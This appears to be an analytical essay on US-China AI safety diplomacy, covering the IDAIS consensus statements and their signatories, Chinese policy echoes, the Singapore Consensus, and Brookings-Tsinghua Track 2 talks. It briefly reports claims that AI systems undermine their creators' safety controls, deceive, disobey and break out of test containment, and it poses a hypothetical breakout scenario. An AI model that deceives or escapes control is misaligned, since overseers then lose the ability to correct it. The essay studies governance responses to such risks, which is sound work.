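IDAIS's Venice text, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), goes into more detail about institutions. States would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability showing that a model may be close to a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but for a model above them it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

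Futurism complained that the Venice statement emphasized remedies but was relatively vague about the exact risks and how they might arise. The signatories could reply that they had listed the risks in Beijing six months earlier, and that the Venice statement refers to that list by name. The vague thresholds are a bigger problem, because a regulator adopting the scheme would have to decide which abilities to measure, which tests to use, and what score is too high. The scientists would probably answer that nobody knew the right numbers in 2024, which is why they asked for research.

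The Shanghai statement includes the factual claim that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories gave examples and case studies, and other researchers can test the claim. The signatories also asked for systems that are safe by design, rather than systems that developers make safe afterwards.

The London text has the narrowest subject and the most practical advice. The signatories want governments to protect hospitals, power grids and water supplies against AI-enabled attacks, and to make DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. They want companies to give trusted defenders early access to a powerful new model so that the defenders can repair the weaknesses it finds. They also want legal rules, not only voluntary promises, to make developers test models and sometimes delay their release.

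Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original of the London statement with the official Chinese translation, and the two differ in places. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they should promise to work together on prevention. The English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These look like translation errors, but the first affects the statement's main request. An official in Beijing and one in Washington could each quote the statement accurately and disagree about whether it calls for cooperation.

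### The one-year forecast

The London signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The forecast can't fail before that year ends in April 2027, but it could already have come true.

Other people had reasons to worry about the same thing. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Anthropic's Mythos model had upset everyone's assumptions about what the best systems could do. In September, China's main AI standards committee discussed industry reports of models breaking out of containment during company tests. Both concern what AI systems can do, whereas the forecast is about who can use them, such as criminals gaining a government's powers.

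The forecast is correct only if AI has given attackers with little skill or money and no state backing an ability that investigators had previously seen only in states. The signatories did not list which abilities they meant by "certain", so they could probably claim success after quite a minor incident. A year without such attacks would not disprove the forecast, because it is about access, and a group might have the ability without using it.

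### Who signs, and who doesn't

The Oxford statement had 19 signatories, Beijing 24, Venice 31 and Shanghai 32. These 106 signatures came from 58 people, and 21 of the 32 Shanghai signatories had signed an earlier statement. Six people signed all four: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Heide and Gleave were organisers, and other Safe AI Forum staff signed the Venice and Shanghai texts, so the lists can make the agreement look somewhat broader than it was.

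The Chinese signatories include people close to government. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The Western signatories are mostly academics and people from nonprofits. Nobody on the four lists gives a US government affiliation or a Russian one.

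The companies that build the most advanced systems are also poorly represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice, but no signatory lists OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer. On the Chinese side, people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Stepfun have signed, but nobody from Alibaba or DeepSeek has.

Critics can object that people who already agree have little to learn from one another, and that their agreement tells outsiders little about what the rest of their profession thinks. The Chinese computer scientist Wen Gao, for example, is on none of the four lists, though he once led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reports that Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risks from highly capable AI, but in July 2024 still described such AI as a distant possibility.

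The signatories disagree about some important things. In February 2025 Fu Ying published an article challenging Bengio's warnings about open models, which anyone can download and change. She argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. The two had already signed the same statements in Beijing and Venice, and they both signed another in Shanghai five months after her article. This suggests that the statements cover only what the signatories agree on.

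The London signatories wrote that delaying a release is particularly important for open models, because nobody can recall them. China has many of the world's leading developers of open models, and its government generally supports them. Yao and Zhang therefore signed a statement that was mildly inconvenient for their own country's industry, which is better evidence of conviction than signing a general warning.

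### Did governments use the texts?

After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used the series' statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang helped to found the series, so his word alone is not enough to establish this.

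International organisations have cited the statements. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, lists the Oxford and Beijing texts in its footnotes, and the World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement when it proposed its own red lines. A footnote shows only that someone knew about the text, and neither organisation regulates AI.

Chinese official documents contain similar ideas, but their drafters credit other sources. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces a framework that China's standards committee, TC260, released the day after the Venice statement. The committee wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. That initiative includes a call to keep AI under human control, an idea that resembles the IDAIS statements but was in Chinese policy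 before IDAIS existed. The foreign ministry had published the initiative by 20 October, when the Oxford meeting was only just ending, and the phrase comes from ethical norms that a science ministry committee issued in 2021. Xue Lan, who chaired that committee, later signed the IDAIS statements.

The red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024 could have influenced Chinese policy. That July, the Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The call appeared in a major policy document, in a passage that also covers natural disasters and biosecurity. Sheehan thinks public warnings by leading scientists contributed to the leadership's stronger statements, since Chinese academics often have more say in policy than American ones. However, the official explanation of the document mentions jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not AI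 escaping human control.

The clearest borrowing appeared in February 2025, when a new body called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented itself in Paris as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, reproduce part of its launch document. Several phrases closely resemble the Beijing and Venice statements:

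| IDAIS, 2024 | CnAISDA, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| "set early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "set early warning thresholds" |
| "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
| "cooperation on AI safety and governance is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | "cooperation on AI safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions" |

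One of these could be a coincidence, but four in a document of about a page almost certainly mean that its drafters were working from the statements or had helped write them. The second is more likely, because Yao's and Xue's institutes hosted the launch. The signatories were therefore largely reusing their own words. The Chinese version is weaker on one point, because it calls for early warnings about dangerous systems but leaves out the thresholds.

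CnAISDA's leaders say it has government support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. In June 2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not test models. Singer and colleagues think its main purpose was to represent China abroad. They trace its origins to several international contacts, with IDAIS as one of them, along with the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and a conference in Beijing in June 2024, where Chinese panellists warmed to the idea of an institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. Their analysis is careful, but they have some ties to the dialogues. Guest wrote the dialogue guide with Heide, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the paper, had signed the Venice statement.

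On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, CAICT and several partners released CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added precautions against the risks of advanced AI to voluntary promises that Chinese companies had made the previous December. One day was far too short for the meeting's statement to change the framework, but two CAICT employees had just signed the statement, so the same people were working on both.

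Similar wording can also have different meanings. In Oxford and Venice the scientists called AI safety a global public good. The government's action plan, which Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) printed on the same day in July, states that AI itself can be an international public good. The scientists' phrase is an argument for sharing safety research, while the government's is an argument for spreading the technology.

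Later Chinese texts are closer to the scientists' concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a second version of the TC260 framework, from September 2025. Its drafters recommend "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in case people lose control of a system, which resembles the Oxford request for rapid shutdown. The framework is not binding. Its contributors came from regulators, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer do not mention IDAIS among the framework's origins.

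In July 2026 Xi called for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control", and that September TC260 named deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and other official remarks. MIRI, an American group that wants an international agreement on AI, has a reason to choose encouraging remarks, but none of the official passages it quotes refers to IDAIS. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* said Xi's speech was his first known mention of AI-specific loss of control, but doubted that it shows he shares safety researchers' concern. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

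A missing citation is only weak evidence against Zhang, because Chinese officials have good reason to credit Xi's initiative rather than a meeting that a foreign nonprofit organised. But they could have learned about these risks from the AI companies' own reports, which TC260 discusses, or from the systems themselves. AI safety returned to the two governments' agenda in May 2026, and ChinaTalk connected its return with Mythos, not with the statement that scientists had signed in London a month earlier.

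Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign safety commitments at an intergovernmental summit, in Seoul. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was among the executives who met the scientists in Beijing, and his company signed the commitments in 2025. The meeting may have made both men more open to signing, but a simpler explanation is that the summit's hosts were asking companies around the world to sign.

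Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have begun to measure several of the dangers the scientists warned about. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), they assess models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, which correspond closely to two of the Beijing red lines. One of the researchers, Lu Chaochao, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. But the researchers may have got the idea from Western laboratories, which run similar tests.

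Zhang's claim is therefore plausible but unproven for China, and the evidence for "many governments" is weaker. The IDAIS texts demonstrably influenced one document, from an organisation that the signatories' institutes launched.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists from rival states can also agree on what to study without making political demands. More than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sets out research problems in assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. One problem is metrology, the science of measurement, which researchers would need to improve before anyone could set the thresholds the Venice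 signatories wanted.

Experts met again on 18 and 19 May 2026 to prepare a second edition. *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers, under a steering committee of fourteen. According to a note, contributors' views are their own and not necessarily those of their organisations. Being a contributor also means less than being a signatory. A contributor helped with the report and agreed to be named in it, but a specialist in audits may have no opinion on the chapter about control, whereas a signatory to a two-page IDAIS statement can reasonably expect questions about any sentence in it.

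This lower commitment seems to make it easier for some people to take part. Eight of the fourteen committee members had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. The other six include Zhou Bowen, whose name was missing from the Shanghai statement; an official from a Singapore government agency; and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Google. Singapore's government is also a more neutral host than an American nonprofit or a Chinese state laboratory.

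The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities. Such a list is harder to ignore than a demand for a treaty, because a funder or a doctoral student can act on it without anyone's permission. But it sets no rules that a government could break, and a government could fund every project on it and still release a dangerous system. Many laboratories were already studying these problems, so showing that the list has worked would require finding grants or research programmes that changed because of it.

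### Repetition and enforcement

By 2025 the statements about red lines had arguably become repetitive. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai texts all mention them, and several of the same people, including Gleave and Tse, also signed the separate Global Call for AI Red Lines. Some requests became weaker. The demand for a third of research budgets became "a significant fraction" in Venice, and the London text gives no figure.

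Repeating these statements has some value between rivals, because each new one shows both governments that scientists on the other side are still worried and willing to sign, even though relations have worsened. The warnings have also shifted from the possible extinction of humanity, in 2023, to a warning in 2026 of attacks on hospitals within a year, which officials can act on with agencies they already have.

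The signatories know they cannot enforce any of this, so they ask states for audits and suggest that countries make access to their markets depend on meeting safety standards. The London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. Four months later, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reported that the American delegate at an international meeting on AI governance had stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. In the consultations before the meeting, most groups had ranked safety first, but governments had ranked it below help for countries with less AI capacity.

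Scientists cannot make governments meet their requests, but they could publish a record of which ones each government has met. IDAIS publishes its statements and signatories but no such record. Many of the entries would be simple to look up, such as whether a country legally requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The Chinese signatories are best placed to check China's entries, but for some of them, reporting that China had not met a request would be much riskier than signing another warning.

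## What have off-the-record US-China talks on AI achieved?

The IDAIS scientists ended their first meeting with a public statement. Another series of US-China talks on AI, which began four years earlier, has published much less. In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) ran a session on AI at a forum it hosted. Researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister about starting a dialogue on AI and national security, and the two sides first met that October. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event about the talks. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports 14 rounds by June 2026.

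The dialogue is Track 2, but some of its members have been close to government. Colin Kahl, who led the American side in 2024, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the administration then in office. Other participants have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS. They meet in third countries, sometimes alongside the Munich Security Conference, and met online during the pandemic. Two private foundations have funded the dialogue.

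Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said the founders feared an arms race. AI was improving quickly, as the program AlphaGo had shown by beating the best human players of the board game Go, and the two governments had almost no way to discuss their plans for it. He also thought that rules on nuclear weapons had started with the two superpowers and spread from there, so he wanted to begin with two countries. The experts discussed how weapons identify targets, what data developers train the weapons on, and whether the weapons can comply with international law.

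### What the two teams published

In spring 2024, a few weeks before the two governments held their own talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed several points of agreement. AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

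This was one side's readout, not a joint statement. It says that the United States has a "notable lead" in military AI and should seek its allies' support for its own vision, claims that the Chinese participants are very unlikely to have signed.

The two teams' main joint project has been a glossary, because they found that they could not discuss autonomous weapons precisely without knowing what the other side meant by its terms. In February 2024 they took up the first six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction". Each team explained the definitions its own government's agencies had published, and they compared the two without trying to agree on shared definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared that August, with nine more terms added in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese team published its own version,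 Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, a distinction that was important in the Cold War argument over missile defence.

Progress has been slow. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). But like the nuclear security glossary of 2008, the definitions are safe to publish, and a negotiator could use them to spot a misunderstanding before it got into an agreement. The definitions do not explain why they differ, which is probably what the experts needed to discuss in private.

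Some participants have also published under their own names. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, members of both delegations, including Sisson, wrote about how governments might manage military AI.

### Deniability without trust

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, defended it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. He said unofficial experts can look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies while their governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Like Founders Pledge, he stressed that officials have no time to study every problem themselves. He compared the dialogue to a UN group of cybersecurity experts he had served in, because governments could also reject that group's conclusions.

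Calling the deniability "total" is a slight exaggeration. A government can disown what the experts conclude, but few people in Beijing would have believed that Kahl's former colleagues knew nothing about his meetings. Organisers also weaken deniability when they claim credit for an official agreement, because opponents can then attack the agreement as something private citizens arranged with a rival.

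Edelman also said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He was talking about governments, so this is compatible with what Xiao had said at the 2025 event. She said the experts had built trust among themselves, though she called their progress limited. The dialogue's survival supports Edelman's view. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended several official dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks continued through that crisis and two changes of American president, so both governments presumably saw some benefit in them, or at least no harm. There is much less public evidence that any participant disclosed anything that posed a real risk to their own side.

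Ryan Hass, who runs the Brookings China Center, said on the podcast that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others made a lot of progress. That sounds realistic, although someone could also use it to excuse almost any run of disappointing meetings.

### The official meeting in Geneva

At their November 2023 summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. An American who took part in unofficial talks gave those talks much of the credit. This person said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that AI probably would not otherwise have been among the leaders' seven planned results, because officials on both sides had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they would recommend it. The argument is reasonable, but the speaker was anonymous and was praising their own work. ChatGPT had also come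 out a year before the summit, and most governments were already thinking about AI by then.

The official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks helped lay the groundwork for the meeting and that it focused on military uses of AI. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) says instead that the two sides compared their approaches to governing AI and particularly emphasised the safety of advanced systems. Sun works at CISS, so he would have had good reason to mention it if the agenda had come from his own centre's dialogue.

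Outside experts have since judged the Geneva meeting a failure because the Americans came to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. Hass, a former official who took part in the private dialogue but was not in the Geneva delegation, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

If Hass is right, the failure also counts against the claim that private talks had prepared the way for official ones. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times by then, and Brookings had just written that the official and unofficial talks could inform one another. Well-connected people talking unofficially should be good at discovering that one government wants to discuss dangerous models and the other wants to discuss chips. Perhaps they did, and nobody in government acted on the warning.

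### The agreement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the Brookings event two months later that the private dialogue had identified this as an area of agreement and that the presidents had "endorsed this principle". He did not say that the dialogue had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

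That is unlikely, because the glossary had come out only eleven weeks earlier, it gave separate definitions rather than common ones, and none of its first six terms concerned nuclear command. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead credits the official Geneva meeting, which Hass called shambolic.

Kahl's version has better support, because Brookings had published nearly the same principle more than six months before the presidents met. But the United States did not need to learn the principle from the dialogue, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop". If the private talks made a difference, they probably did so by showing that China could accept such a sentence. The American experts could have told Washington that their Chinese counterparts had no objection, and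 American diplomats could then have proposed it with little risk of refusal. The dialogue would then have served as a trial balloon, but no official or document has confirmed that this happened. Kimmel writes that the two governments also started a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, which would have been a more direct channel.

The agreement covers only the final decision to launch, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. If an AI system mistakenly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president can start a nuclear war without breaking the agreement. Outsiders also have no way to check how either country makes its launch decisions. Sun Chenghao of CISS, one of the Chinese experts quoted by aisafetychina, thinks keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether is unrealistic. He wants China and the United States to work out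 detailed controls and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. The two leaders did make the principle common knowledge, because each had now publicly accepted it in front of the other.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. When Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open an official dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aim would be to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors.

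The private talks had covered similar topics. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a Brookings report from earlier in 2026 on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. This is a much closer match than the glossary and the nuclear agreement. But Bessent did not need a think tank to alert him to the danger. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos model had just found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent was already warning American banks about AI-enabled attacks.

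Bessent expected the talks to begin within eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At those trade talks, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and he left chip export controls out of the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this before China had replied. Leaving out export controls avoided one of the problems that had spoiled the Geneva meeting. American officials could have learned to do this from the private talks, from their own files or from Singer's article, in which he had publicly advised against trading chips for safety.

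Later that month, Xi visited Washington. The governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a report on the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Such differences were probably familiar to the experts who had spent years comparing definitions.

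People at both host institutions had called for something like the incident channel. Xiao suggested one in May, and three weeks before the summit *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposed emergency contact points. Kyle Chan of Brookings had also recommended official channels for communicating about AI risks. This is the best evidence that the two institutions had influence in 2026, but Xiao and Chan made their suggestions in public, so anyone in either government could have read them without hearing anything from the private meetings.

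A channel is also useless if nobody answers. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to use a crisis telephone link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In October 2026 Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussions of incidents that were already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). This would at least get officials used to talking to each other before an emergency.

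On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second probably would not. As of late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet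 again in Miami in mid-December.

The leaders' agreement resembles the 2024 Brookings readout, which said AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight. The readout was vague about how much oversight would be enough, and so was the agreement two years later.

### What the press learned about two other meetings

In the week after the official Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts held unofficial talks in Thailand. Two of the Americans told DefenseScoop about the talks beforehand, on condition that it published nothing until they had ended. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. DefenseScoop did not name the other, a former senior official, or the organiser of the talks.

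They described an exercise from earlier meetings in the series, in which one imaginary country's AI-enabled weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first country says the algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly realised that nobody would believe this when relations were tense, since a government would say the same thing after a deliberate attack. The former official thought the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

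The experts therefore worked on standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Suppose the pilot's government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. An apology doesn't help it decide, because the other country would apologise either way. Now suppose both countries have agreed in advance to keep certain test records. The records would show a fault after eight in ten accidents, but also after two in ten deliberate attacks, because someone had forged them. If the records show a fault, the government should be 80 per cent sure that the attack was an accident.

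The Americans met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. The public rarely gets such a specific account of how an unofficial dialogue reaches a government. The account shows that officials would hear the proposals, but not that they adopted any.

Because DefenseScoop waited, the article could not affect what people said in Thailand. It gave outsiders a rare look at how such talks work, but only from the American side. It could also have made participants more guarded in later meetings. The former official recalled that, in an earlier argument about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official had suggested a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The article does not name him, but everyone at the table could identify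 him, as could any superior who had read a report of the meeting.

The Financial Times revealed that AI company staff had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Both governments already knew about the meetings, so they probably learned little from the report. But it exposed the companies to questions about why their staff were meeting people from Chinese state-backed institutions. Outsiders had no text or proposal to judge, and no public evidence shows whether the report made the companies more cautious.

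### Who can afford to take part

Closeness to the state qualifies Chinese participants for these talks but also limits what they can say, as it did for the Soviet participants at Pugwash. Chan argues that a "green light from the top" matters in China, but experts with good access also have more to lose by departing from official policy. They can sometimes depart from it slightly. In her September article, Xiao wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the AI dialogue, and that the Americans were shaping much of it as a result. Her criticism was polite and aimed at improving the talks, but she was criticizing her own government under her own name.

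Americans face a different kind of suspicion. Kimmel writes that some policymakers regard China as the greatest AI safety risk and think it uses long talks to delay any change. An expert who attends such talks may later find it harder to get a government job, and a company that takes part may attract unwelcome attention from regulators. Xiao says that researchers have less and less direct contact, and that they should not have to worry that a good-faith discussion will make future travel harder. Meeting in a third country helps with visas, but it doesn't protect participants from being questioned when they get home.

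The experts who know the most about the technology could also disclose the most sensitive information. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that unofficial talks could reveal how advanced a country's offensive capabilities are. Singer thinks the two sides can discuss how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not share particular techniques, such as the prompts that extract sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models.

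Confidentiality is harder to agree on when one side openly hopes to learn the other's secrets. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the renewed official talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may be a good way to defend the talks in Washington, but it also seems to give Beijing a reason to send delegates who know very little.

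Participants in private talks may also be too optimistic about what governments will accept. Before the September summit, Kimmel asked seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress, nuclear risk and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was only thirteen people, most of whom Kimmel found through personal contacts, but the gap is a reason to be careful when participants describe their own influence.

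Private discussions that resemble an official decision are also easy to find. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Suppose each has an independent 20 per cent chance of discussing an idea that the two governments later adopt for unrelated reasons. The probability that at least one dialogue discussed it is then 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 per cent, and its organisers could sincerely believe that they had influenced the decision.

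Records of the briefings would be much better evidence than resemblance. The Pentagon may have notes on what the Thailand delegation proposed in May 2024 and which officials followed up, and historians may eventually be able to read them.

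## How can one dialogue protect candour and still publish?

Historians may eventually read officials' notes on the private AI talks, but organisers who want to influence policy have to publish something sooner. They can leave out names, let participants choose whether to sign, delay a text until it is safer to release, or publish the technical work and keep the political argument private. What readers can properly conclude from a text depends on which option the organisers chose, and readers can easily conclude too much.

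### Twenty experts and a 24-hour rule

Suppose ten experts from each of two rival states spend two days discussing AI accidents. They draft a one-page statement whose most useful clause asks each government to alert the other within 24 hours if an AI system breaks out of a test environment. Sixteen would sign it as it stands. Another three agree with all of it, but their employers do not let them sign public statements. The twentieth is free to sign but objects to the clause because she thinks 24 hours is too short.

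| Procedure | What comes out | What readers can rightly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must sign | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unsigned readout | The draft, with a note that some participants wanted a longer deadline | The organisers heard these ideas |
| Committee statement | The draft, from an organising committee of five | Those five support it |
| Optional signature | The draft with 16 names | At least 16 participants accept every clause |
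| Naming only some participants | A readout and the names of 12 people who don't mind publicity | Those 12 attended |
| Release after a year | The draft with 17 names, because one expert has changed jobs | Those 17 accept a text written a year earlier |
| Public technical paper | Six authors' method for telling a breakout from an ordinary fault | Whether the method works, if they test it |
| Private meetings first, statement later | A revised clause with 17 names, after six months | Those 17 accept the revised clause |

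If everyone must sign, three employers who were not in the room can stop publication. An unsigned readout avoids this, is quick to produce, and can report disagreements that a joint statement would usually leave out. But a minister can easily ignore it because nobody has vouched for it. Pugwash (2013) published a summary of this kind after 21 Indians and Pakistanis met in Islamabad under the Chatham House Rule in June 2010. Christiansen, who has regularly written Pugwash's meeting reports, says they are not consensus documents.

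A committee statement gives readers five people to hold responsible. But readers may assume everyone at the meeting agreed with it, as a news agency did with Pugwash's Hiroshima Declaration.

Organisers who make signing optional have to be careful with the attendance list. Suppose 20 people attend and 16 sign, and only one of the other four objects to a clause in the statement. If the organisers publish all 20 names next to the signatures, readers may take all four for opponents, and three of them might have to explain a disagreement they never had. The organisers could keep the attendance list private, or let the objector sign with a written reservation about that clause.

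The organisers could also publish a count. "Nineteen of the twenty participants supported the 24-hour clause" names nobody and is far more informative than "some participants". Outsiders would have to trust the organisers to count honestly, and in a small group they might still guess who disagreed.

A technical paper avoids making a political request. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a working group's paper on centres through which India and Pakistan could exchange warnings and reduce nuclear risks. The group left the two governments to decide whether to set up the centres. Leaving out the request makes a paper easier to sign, but a government can agree with every technical point and still do nothing.

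More private meetings could resolve the objector's concern. At the second meeting, she explains that a laboratory may need a day just to establish that a breakout has happened. Her colleagues change the deadline to 24 hours after the laboratory confirms the breakout, and she signs. The change improves the clause and gains it more support. But neither government has a text to quote for six months, and the three experts with cautious employers still cannot sign.

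### Getting the timing right

Pugwash kept a draft framework for the official nuclear negotiations secret for about four years. Well-placed Americans and representatives of the Iranian political system worked on it at four secret Pugwash meetings in The Hague and Geneva in 2008. Pugwash's secretary general then took the draft back and forth between the governments, and Pugwash published it in June 2012. Iran and six major powers reached an interim agreement in November 2013. Christiansen notes similarities between the two texts, but one person involved told him that many of the same people had taken part in other initiatives, so nobody could say where each idea came from.

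During those years, officials could comment on the draft without anyone asking them to defend it. Once it was published, outsiders could compare it with the eventual agreement. By then the governments had already been discussing the text, so they learned nothing new from its publication.

The Ottawa Dialogue fared worse. This series of unofficial talks between Indians and Pakistanis, most of them retired officials and officers, began in 2009 under Peter Jones, a former Canadian diplomat who teaches at the University of Ottawa. Its members agreed on a proposal to demilitarise the Siachen Glacier, a Himalayan battlefield. According to Christiansen, the text came out prematurely, and journalists and serving officers in India accused the retired generals of giving away a strategic asset.

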